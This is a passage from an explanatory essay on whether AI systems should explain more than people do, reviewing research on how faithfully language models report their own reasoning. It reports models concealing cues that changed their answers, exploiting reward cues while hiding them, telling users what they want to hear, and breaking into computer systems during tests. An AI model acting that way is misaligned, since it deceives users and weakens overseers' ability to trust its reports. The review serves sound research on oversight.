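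An AI system's **track record** could easily be better documented than a doctor's. At the Flemish rate of one serious infection per 185 sick children, somebody would have to follow about 3,700 children to see how a family doctor handled 20 such infections. Patients almost never have such a record, so they rely on the reputation of the profession. Developers can test a model on thousands of past cases before it is used with patients, and trials like the Swedish one can add to its record. Abgrall and colleagues also ask for continuing safety checks and a procedure for reporting harm.

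Clinicians are trusted partly because their colleagues can object. Another doctor can examine the same child and disagree. Staff can disagree with an AI system too, but Kahneman and Klein warn that people become passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge. The clinicians who followed deliberately biased models, even when shown heatmaps, show how weak this safeguard can be. The safeguard also matters more for AI, because a flaw in a widely used model can affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. But once someone finds the flaw, the developer can correct it everywhere.

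A parent can ask what is worrying the doctor. The answer may be partly guesswork, but the question may make the doctor look at the child again and notice that the breathing has changed. A risk score alone gives the parent no way to ask follow-up questions. A language model can answer them, though its answers may not reflect how it actually reached its output. Users can also change one fact about the child and run a model again from scratch, which isn't possible with a doctor, who will remember the first judgment.

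**Liability.** Doctors who make serious mistakes can face lawsuits and lose their careers. Kahneman and Klein think personal risk may be one reason the experts Klein studied seem less prone to overconfidence. Engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence. A model can't pay damages or lose a career, so the law has to hold the developer, the hospital or the clinician responsible. Abgrall and colleagues ask how clinicians can take responsibility for decisions based on a model they don't fully understand. Holding clinicians solely liable would also give the developer, who is the one able to fix the model, less reason to fix it. Developers who share the liability have a reason to build in some of the caution that personal risk encourages in doctors, for example by making the model refer more doubtful cases to a person.

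## Should AI systems have to explain more than people do?

It seems inconsistent to demand full explanations from machines when people accept decisions from humans who can't fully explain themselves. Patients, for example, accept a doctor's unexplained judgment, partly because of the doctor's training, licence and colleagues.

In 2017 Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, told an audience in Sydney that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that this "may not be the true explanation" (Computerworld, *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*). He thought machine learning might come to work the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another to explain them. A refused loan applicant who is told they had too little collateral can't tell if the real reason was the colour of their skin, whether a person or a machine made the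 decision. Norvig therefore wanted people to check large numbers of decisions for bias as well as asking for explanations.

### The double standard argument

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues developed the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to demands for access to a system's inner workings. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

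1. AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. People accept human decision makers despite their limited transparency.
3. Nothing else about AI systems justifies asking more of them.
4. So demanding more transparency from AI systems than from people is a double standard.

Zerilli and colleagues rely on psychological evidence that people misjudge their own reasons, and they add examples from the law. A judge may say how much weight each factor had in a sentencing decision, but not how their brain arrived at those weights. A judge may also settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, so that part of a judge's reasoning gets little scrutiny. Methods such as LIME can estimate how much weight a model gives each factor, which is about as much as judges disclose.

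In 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this could delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues fear that such a rule would keep these systems out of the fields where they could do the most good, while people in those fields kept giving brief reasons that nobody can verify.

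They think the standard should depend on the stakes, so a parole decision should get closer scrutiny than a film recommendation, whether a person or an AI system makes it. But they would probably accept a stricter standard for AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

### Giving a reason as a commitment

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that the first step overlooks what people do when they give reasons. Suppose a manager says they rejected a job applicant for lack of experience. This may be false, but it commits the manager to treating experience as important. If they reject the next applicant for a reason that conflicts with this, colleagues can accuse them of inconsistency. The manager therefore has an incentive to make experience count from now on, so a reason that was false at first can become true of later decisions. Philosophers call this kind of self-regulation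 "mindshaping".

Peters contrasts this with a black box explained by a separate program. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, which correlates with age in its data, and the program attributes the prediction to age. The program doesn't make the model start using age, so the explanation stays false until a developer notices. A human judge who gave the same false reason would be under some pressure to make later decisions fit it.

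Peters cites follow-ups to the choice blindness experiment, in which people defended choosing photographs of faces they hadn't chosen. When participants later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another study, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate political statements and then misled some of them about their answers. Many didn't notice, and explained views they hadn't expressed. Their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

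The results fit Peters's account, but other explanations are possible. *The right face at the wrong place* suggests that people may change their preferences to resolve a conflict with what they think they chose, remember an item better because they think they chose it, or want to be consistent. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports an experiment in which researchers secretly altered witnesses' answers about an event. When the witnesses didn't notice, 68% of their answers in a later memory test had changed in the direction of the alteration. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. Commitment to a reason is unlikely to explain why someone remembers an event differently, so memory may also account for some of the persistence in the other studies.

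Sticking to a choice is also different from acting on the reason given for it. Someone who praised a face for its smile may choose that face again without giving smiles any more weight when they see new faces. Peters's argument that people do live up to their reasons is more indirect: others seldom accuse them of inconsistency, which would be surprising if their reasons were usually wrong. But a rejected applicant sees only one of the manager's decisions, and as Norvig pointed out, one decision often can't reveal a bias. The pressure to be consistent is probably strongest where colleagues review many decisions, and Peters mentions medicine and the courts as examples.

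Even a commitment that works perfectly comes too late for the first applicant. If the manager rejected them because of their ethnicity but cited a lack of experience, later applicants may get fairer treatment, but the first still has a false explanation and no way to challenge the real reason.

Peters also argues that human intuition can have transparent origins. A doctor may learn explicit rules, practise them until they become automatic, and eventually forget the reasons for them. The doctor's judgment is then opaque, but it rests on reasons that other people have examined. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine*, similarly argues that the social environment of human decisions can explain them in a way that isn't available for AI. This helps explain why a medical degree is informative. Peters acknowledges, however,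 that people can absorb prejudices from their surroundings in the same way.

A language model doesn't fit Peters's contrast neatly, because the same network can write both the decision and the reason. The reason then stays in the conversation and can influence what the model writes next. A lender could also put approved reasons in the model's instructions, or a developer could train the model to make decisions that match its stated reasons. But such a commitment may be weak. When Anthropic reran the Claude Mythos 5 cybersecurity incident, a reminder of which systems were in scope became less effective as the model took more turns after reading it.

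A reason the model gives one applicant won't normally affect its decision about the next, because each application starts a new conversation. The lender would have to carry the reason over and test whether the model follows it. If the reason was missed payments, the lender can change only the missed payments in thousands of applications and see whether the decisions change. Nobody can test a loan officer so thoroughly. The lender also has a reputation to lose and can face legal penalties, so it makes more sense to hold the lender, rather than the model, responsible for applying the reason consistently.

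Without such tests, an explanation that sounds human could mislead people. Peters warns that people trust someone who gives reasons partly because they expect that person to act on those reasons, and that they may wrongly expect the same of an AI system.

### Do people understand judges better than algorithms?

People may accept human decisions partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this in three experiments with about 400 people each. Participants rated how well they understood how a person or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, evaluates video interviews with job applicants, or diagnoses disease from scans. Half had to explain the process in detail first. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

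| Decision maker | Rated before explaining | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

After having to explain a decision process, people were less confident that they understood it, and their confidence fell more for human decision makers than for algorithms. In decisions about defendants, the gap in confidence between the judge and the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. People still felt they understood recruiters better than an algorithm, by 0.80 points.

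Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person would do it in much the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk, and told others that people find it very difficult. This changed how well participants thought they understood their own way of judging risk. Those told it was easy also overestimated their understanding of a judge's process by more. When they had to explain that process, their ratings of how well they understood it fell by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 in the other group. For an algorithm, the message did not significantly change how far ratings fell.

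They also asked some people to describe how they differed from a radiologist before rating how well they understood one. These people's ratings fell by only 0.36 points after they explained the process, compared with 1.06 for people who hadn't described the differences. Thinking about the differences seems to have made them less likely to assume that the radiologist works the way they imagine they would.

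The ratings measure how well people felt they understood a decision maker, but nobody tested how well they could predict its decisions. Imagining oneself in a judge's place could still be a useful guide, and probably a better one than imagining oneself as an algorithm. But the experiments suggest that people are too comfortable with human decisions.

Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that holding more accurate algorithms to higher standards than people could be bad for society. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, replies that "more accurate" is an important condition that needs clear evidence in fields such as hiring, healthcare and punishment. Bonezzi and colleagues' results also support a different conclusion, since someone who realises that they don't understand judges as well as they thought could demand more from judges instead of less from algorithms. The double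 standard argument uses people's acceptance of human decisions as its benchmark, which is a poor one because that acceptance rests on an illusion of understanding.

When asked directly, people do want human judges to justify their decisions. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked people about bail decisions, using real cases from Florida. In one experiment, 200 people considered humans and AIs that advised a judge, and in the other, 194 considered humans and AIs that made the decision. Each person read eight cases, four with a human and four with an AI, and rated their agreement with statements about different kinds of responsibility, including a duty to justify the advice or decision.

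Participants agreed more strongly with the duty to justify than with any other kind of responsibility, for both humans and AI. Their ratings of this duty did not differ significantly between human and AI judges. They rated it 0.17 points lower for AI advisers than for human advisers on a seven-point scale, a slightly less strict standard for AI. Participants saw humans as having more authority and skill, but blamed humans and AI to a similar degree.

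These results seem to conflict with three other experiments that Bonezzi and colleagues mention, in which people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from humans. One possible reason is that Lima and colleagues asked everyone about both humans and AI, which may have encouraged consistent answers. People may also think that judges and algorithms should both justify their decisions, but want to know more about how an algorithm works. The participants were younger and more liberal than the American population, so the wider public might answer differently.

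### Is human opacity safer?

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill argues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, other differences can justify holding them to a higher standard of transparency. The processes behind human decisions evolved slowly in similar environments, so they are fairly stable, much the same from person to person, and comparatively safe. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill's extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips as a strange way of fulfilling its instructions, something no human decision maker would do, however little they understood their own mind.

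Hill applies the same reasoning to discrimination. People will continue to discriminate in predictable ways, but an AI system might find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill would also not trust humans with decisions if they changed as fast as AI and were as indifferent to other people's concerns as AI might be, so the objection isn't simply that AI is different from humans.

An AI system can be safer than people on average and still fail in ways that people don't know to look for. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, report that in a 2016 crash, a Tesla's automated driving system seems to have mistaken another vehicle for part of the sky, so it neither braked nor turned. A human driver might have hit the vehicle too, but not for that reason. Reed and colleagues add that, until then, Teslas driving themselves had far fewer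 accidents than human drivers would have caused.

The strength of Hill's argument depends on what the system can do. A lender's model that outputs only a score might discriminate in an unexpected way, but it can't take over a factory. A language model that can run programs and use the internet has many more ways to cause harm. Its reasoning may look familiar because it learns largely from human writing, but it can still make mistakes that people rarely make. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, switched into Russian without being asked, which a human adviser would be very unlikely to do. Developers also replace language models often, so experience with one version may not be a good guide to the next.

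Training a language model to act on its stated reasons would help in the situations the training covers, but Hill is concerned about what the model might do elsewhere. Asking it for more reasons wouldn't solve this either, because, as Hill points out, a system's ability to produce plausible reasons could hide a dangerous process. The argument is therefore a much better case for more testing and inspection of AI systems than for longer explanations from them.

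Zerilli and colleagues had already answered a related objection, that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They replied that a supreme court can too, and that higher-stakes decisions need more scrutiny whoever makes them. This is persuasive, although in practice it would mean more scrutiny for a widely used model than for one loan officer.

The other objection is that an algorithm can't be fined, dismissed or jailed for its mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such penalties because, unlike machines, they can have bad motives. This reply was stronger when the machines were credit-scoring systems and medical classifiers. Language models can develop tendencies that nobody intended, and in 2026 some broke into real computer systems during tests. They may not need human-like motives to do something a person would be punished for.

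### When more information is available

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also philosophers, describe two situations that they think justify a higher standard for AI. In the first, people need to know how a system's design led to its decision. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on one sensor to measure the plane's angle. The sensor gave a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down.

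Saying that the software believed the plane was climbing and decided to correct it would explain this in human terms, but it would leave out what engineers most need to know, which is that one faulty sensor could bring down the plane. Engineers can usually examine a program's design in much more detail than anyone can examine a person's brain. They can also change the design, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think people have more responsibility for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's.

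Expecting AI systems to explain more than people do may not be a double standard. When a pilot's mistake causes a crash, investigators look beyond the pilot's stated reasons and may examine training, tiredness and the layout of the cockpit. Günther and Kasirzadeh want important decisions to be as transparent as possible at a reasonable cost. Applied equally to people and machines, this principle requires more transparency from machines because more can be found out about them. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention people's right to privacy as another possible reason for treating them differently.

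A language model trained to act on its stated reasons would still need this kind of investigation. The Boeing software acted on an incorrect indication that the plane was climbing, so checking whether its actions matched its reasons would not have exposed the fault. Researchers can change a language model's activations to test what caused an answer, as they did when they replaced the activations for Texas with those for California. They can't do anything comparable to a loan officer. However, they still can't give a complete account of a large model's design.

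In the second situation, a model uses patterns that have no equivalent in human reasoning. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that decides whether a photograph contains a dog partly by calculating x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³, where each x is the colour value of a pixel. Explaining this by saying that the network believes dogs have four legs would be misleading. An approximate explanation in ordinary words might sound better, but nobody could check that it captured what the network was doing.

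They conclude that people must then rely on an explanation of the system's design. But if nobody can interpret the calculation, a description of it may be no more useful than a printout of the network's parameters. The example seems to be a better argument for avoiding such models when people need reasons than for demanding a more detailed explanation. A language model could give a reason in ordinary words, and training could make its later decisions fit that reason better, but neither would show that the reason accurately described the original calculation.

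### What people and machines can provide

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) recommend holding AI systems, for now, to a similar standard to people. The group, which included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, thinks an AI system should generally be able to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to. Otherwise, companies could avoid their duties by handing decisions to machines. But the group also compares what people and machines can provide, and the differences suggest that the same standard could require different things of each.

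An AI system can keep an exact record of its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs, which is far more than a person can remember. Its designers have to plan for this, because the system can't recover information it has deleted. A doctor can usually say something about an old diagnosis without having prepared an explanation, though the account may be inaccurate. It is therefore reasonable to require records from an AI system before anything has gone wrong, while asking a doctor to record every step would take time away from patients.

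Records also let an investigator repeat a loan decision with only the applicant's race changed, which wouldn't work with a loan officer who remembered the first application. Some changes are harder to make, though. For example, Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that testing a face-recognition security system for gender bias would require a second face identical to the first except for gender.

Repeating a language model's decision takes more preparation. The company has to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and every other input. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so an investigator may need to run the same case many times and count how often each decision occurs. This would also show whether the refusal was due to the facts or to chance, which a single explanation might not reveal.

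Social pressure is less of a concern when asking machines to explain their decisions than when asking people. American courts can't make jurors explain how they reached a verdict, and one justification is that public accountability might push them towards popular but legally wrong decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that AI systems don't need this protection because they don't feel social pressure. That is true of a credit-scoring system, but training based on people's approval can teach a language model to give the answers they want to hear. Investigators should therefore check whether a language model's explanation changes when they hint at the answer they prefer.

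In 2017, it was easier to ask a person an unexpected question than to ask an AI system one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues noted that designers had to choose in advance which terms an AI system's explanations would use, and provide data to teach it those terms. If a lawsuit later concerned age, for instance, and the data had never recorded it, nobody could identify which other information stood in for age. A language model can now discuss age without this preparation, but investigators would still need people's ages to find out whether a lender's model treated older applicants differently.

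NIST, the American government's standards institute, used people as a comparison group in a 2021 report on explainable AI. It set four principles for an explainable system: it should give explanations, its audience should understand them, they should be accurate, and the system should recognise the limits of its knowledge. NIST found that people's explanations of their own decisions were "largely unreliable". It also cited research showing that most of the explanations forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand.

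NIST's verdict on the accuracy of people's explanations is too sweeping, since people choosing between rental homes described quite well how much weight they gave each feature. NIST reports mixed evidence on whether people know the limits of their knowledge. People are often poor at estimating how their ability compares with other people's, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts whether it is right better than chance. Researchers can measure how well an AI system's confidence predicts whether it is right over thousands of cases, without understanding how it reaches its decisions.

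NIST also points out that explaining a decision can make a person worse at it. People are usually poor at detecting lies when they have to state whether someone is lying, but can do better on tasks that reveal their judgment indirectly. Experts may have similar trouble putting automatic skills into words. Recording a model's calculations doesn't change its output in this way, so an employer can require a complete record from a model where requiring a running commentary from an expert would lead to worse decisions.

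## Can language models report why they gave an answer?

Most people couldn't understand a complete record of a language model's calculations, so they are likely to ask the model why it gave an answer. It will nearly always give an explanation that sounds sensible. Researchers have found that these self-reports contain real information about how models behave, but often leave out what changed an answer. They can also wrongly describe how the model did something as simple as adding two numbers.

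### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. They traced the calculation through its activations, as they had done with the sentence about Dallas. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model used parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit:

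- Rough size: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92.
- Last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results. Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method, which children learn at school, proves that 95 is right. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before, so the model's explanation justified the answer without describing what had produced it.

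Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method for adding "in its head". Nothing in this process made the explanation match the method. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments seem to have drawn on general knowledge in their explanations in a similar way. But someone who carries a 1 in their head is paying attention to it and can usually report it.

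Since the tracing method misses much of the computation, something like carrying may also have contributed a little. The researchers did find cases where the model's written reasoning was accurate. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote steps that matched its activations, which represented the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a wrong hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. Someone who saw only the text would have had trouble telling which reasoning was genuine.

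Tracing a single short answer takes a few hours of human effort, so researchers have developed two tests of self-reports that take less work and need only a model's inputs and outputs.

### Does the model mention what changed its answer?

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. A researcher asks the question again, adding that a professor believes the answer is A, and the model now answers A. Since nothing else has changed, the professor's opinion probably caused the switch. If the model's chain of thought discusses only the chemistry, it leaves out that cause.

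Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was listed first, and models then tended to choose the first answer to a new question (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the models' reasoning never mentioned such cues.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of cue. By Young's account, when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign that a chain of thought is complete. A model rewarded in training for exploiting cues did so more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

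Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a cue and then with cues that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written cue changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the model's reasoning in these cases acknowledged the cue's influence.

| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged |
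|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A hidden answer key gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer by breaking into a database | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged cues that involved breaking rules more often than they acknowledged social pressure. This is a problem in everyday use, because people tell a model their opinions far more often than they give it stolen answers. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

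The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size. They also varied with how the researcher ran the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study, probably in part because Young's cues were more explicit.

The measured rates also depended on the judge. A second method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor cue from 53.9% to 97.3%. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an expert and then present its conclusion as its own. The lower figures seem more useful, because someone relying on the explanation needs to know whether the expert's opinion affected the answer.

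Users often don't see the chain of thought, and the final reply is much less informative. Young searched both for keywords and found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young concludes that models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it in their replies. But the prompt instructed the models to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have omitted the cue only because they were short. In either case, a user who sees only the reply doesn't learn that the cue had an influence.

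A more basic limitation is that the test can detect only when a model leaves out an influence that researchers thought to insert. The test also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the professor has no such influence to report.

### Does the explanation help predict other answers?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this problem by testing what people can learn from an explanation. If a model explains truthfully how it decided one case, the explanation should help someone predict how it will decide a similar case. They test this in four steps:

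1. A model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two facts, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and predicts what the first model will say about the new patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
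4. The first model gives its answer about the new patient, and the researchers check both predictions.

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy by ten percentage points, this is more impressive when it had few errors left to correct. Mayne and colleagues therefore calculate a normalised gain, which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

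Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%. Its errors fall from 30 to 20 per 100 predictions, a reduction of one third, so the gain is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33. A rise from 90% to 95% would be a gain of 0.5, because it halves the errors. The gain is zero if the explanations don't help and negative if they make the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped predictors, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. The results were similar when predictors saw a model's chain of thought instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

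These are the best results so far in favour of self-reports, but even the most informative explanations left nearly two thirds of the errors uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. According to Peters's account of why people live up to the reasons they give, colleagues would soon challenge a person who did this.

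Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes and found little sign that the models hid their use of race or sex, which a lender or regulator might particularly worry about. Explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not in race, sex or age. The researchers think this happens because models struggle to describe how they use the facts that matter most to a task, not because they conceal social bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but the profiles were short and the predictions had no real consequences.

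A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even more capable ones. Nisbett and Wilson proposed essentially the same standard for people, whose reports had to be more accurate than an observer's. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

That knowledge need not come from introspection, because the same parameters produce a model's explanation and its next answer. A model trained to treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease will tend to cite chest pain in its explanations and rely on it in its answers. Whether the model introspects is irrelevant to predicting its behaviour, but it matters for understanding what happened inside the model, because a false explanation can still lead to correct predictions. For example, someone who believed Claude's explanation that it carried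 the one would correctly predict that it answers 85 when asked to add 47 and 38, because carrying gives the same answer as the method Claude actually used.

### Can a model notice a planted thought?

If a model can observe its own internal states, changing a state should change what it reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on several Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it read a request to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

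With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so its reports weren't just due to a greater tendency to say yes.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
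3. The model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier output. For this reason, Opus 4.1 had to report the injection before it mentioned the word.
4. The model has an internal representation of being in that state. If someone asks a model what it is thinking about and injects "love", it might write "I am thinking about" out of habit and then "love" because of the injection, without having recognised anything.

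The experiments provide good evidence that the successful trials met the first three conditions. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth is only indirect.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to check its earlier activations when deciding whether an output was its own, though the check is easy to fool.

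Even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 failed about 80% of the time. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When it did notice an injection, it often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey could not verify these details.

### What the model is noticing

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with two large open-weight models and 821 concepts. The models were much better at detecting an injection than at identifying it. At the best layer for each task, Alibaba's Qwen model detected 53.9% of injections but correctly named only 13.9%. It named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of those cases it said "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in that the model detects that something unusual has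 happened and then makes up what it was.

A model may detect something unusual without detecting that it happened inside the model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they used the prompt to push models towards a concept, without editing the activations. Four open-weight models often reported this as an injection, even when the researchers had told them to distinguish the two. They conclude that the models were detecting anomalies in general. They also re-examined earlier experiments in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well, so the models didn't need information about their own activations to do it.

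*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers a partial reply. It points out that an unusual prompt changes a model's activations, just as injecting a concept does, so a model that confuses the two may detect a real change but be wrong about its source. In the paper's experiments, the researchers removed the injection before asking about it, and the model had to give the number of the injected concept in a shuffled list. Models could still identify the concept, even though a lingering tendency to say "bread" wouldn't help them choose the right number. The paper concedes that noticing an anomaly, combined with a remaining trace of the concept, could explain this result.

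Other approaches also give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model did better. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have information about their own behaviour that outsiders can't infer, but that a model may have this ability on one task and lack it on another.

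Models therefore probably have some access to their internal states, but so far this access is too unreliable to explain their decisions. Noticing a strong, artificial disturbance is also much easier than identifying which of many ordinary influences led to a loan refusal.

### Reports that follow the wording

A model's report can change even when its situation hasn't. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models a secretly impossible task: they had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new error. With each action, the model also had to rate its distress from 1 to 7. It could use a tool described as relieving accumulated strain and returning the system to a neutral state, but the tool did nothing to help with the task.

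After using this tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A plainly described status check had a smaller effect. The relief tool's description was enough to produce the full drop, even when the tool returned a neutral message. In two of the four models, the drop persisted when Szeider told them to ignore such language and report only on whether their submissions were succeeding.

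The ratings may have been false, or the wording may have changed an internal state that the ratings then accurately reflected, much as a sugar pill can make a patient really feel better. Szeider's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Either way, the ratings aren't a reliable measure of how the task is going.

Models can also fail to report a state that affects them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a pattern associated with pain into models' activations. The pattern changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where a model formed its answer. They could also train a model to name it without error. But when asked, models that lacked this training reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control conditions.

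### A model that acts on a rule before it can state it

One reason may be that learning to do something and learning to report it take different amounts of training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as caring a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers set the strength of each preference at random, so the model couldn't guess it from common sense. During training, the model learned only which option each character would choose.

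In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight a character gave to each feature. They compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the model's choices, as Morris and colleagues had done with people choosing rental homes. The table gives average correlations at two points in training.

| Point in training | Choices and hidden preferences | Reports and choices |
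|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model made good choices long before it could describe them, and its reports later became accurate without any training on reports. The later correlation is similar to those for people in the rental-home studies, although the model was describing a simple rule that fitted its choices well.

Atkinson and colleagues think the reports improved because further training moved information about the preferences to earlier layers of the network, where the parts that put things into words could use it. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate.

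They also looked for an internal sign that a report was accurate. They built 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, but only one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately. For every model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained network contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of measurements had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, so the accurate models seem to have used more of the same parts for both tasks.

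If this holds more widely, an auditor could judge whether to believe a self-report without knowing the right answer. That would be valuable because people most need self-reports when they can't check them. But the experiment covers one narrow task with a known rule, and a difference between averages doesn't show how often an auditor would be wrong about a single model. Larger scale alone also didn't guarantee accurate reports. Among the models trained in the ordinary way, those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up giving reports that tended to contradict their choices.

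### Training models to explain themselves

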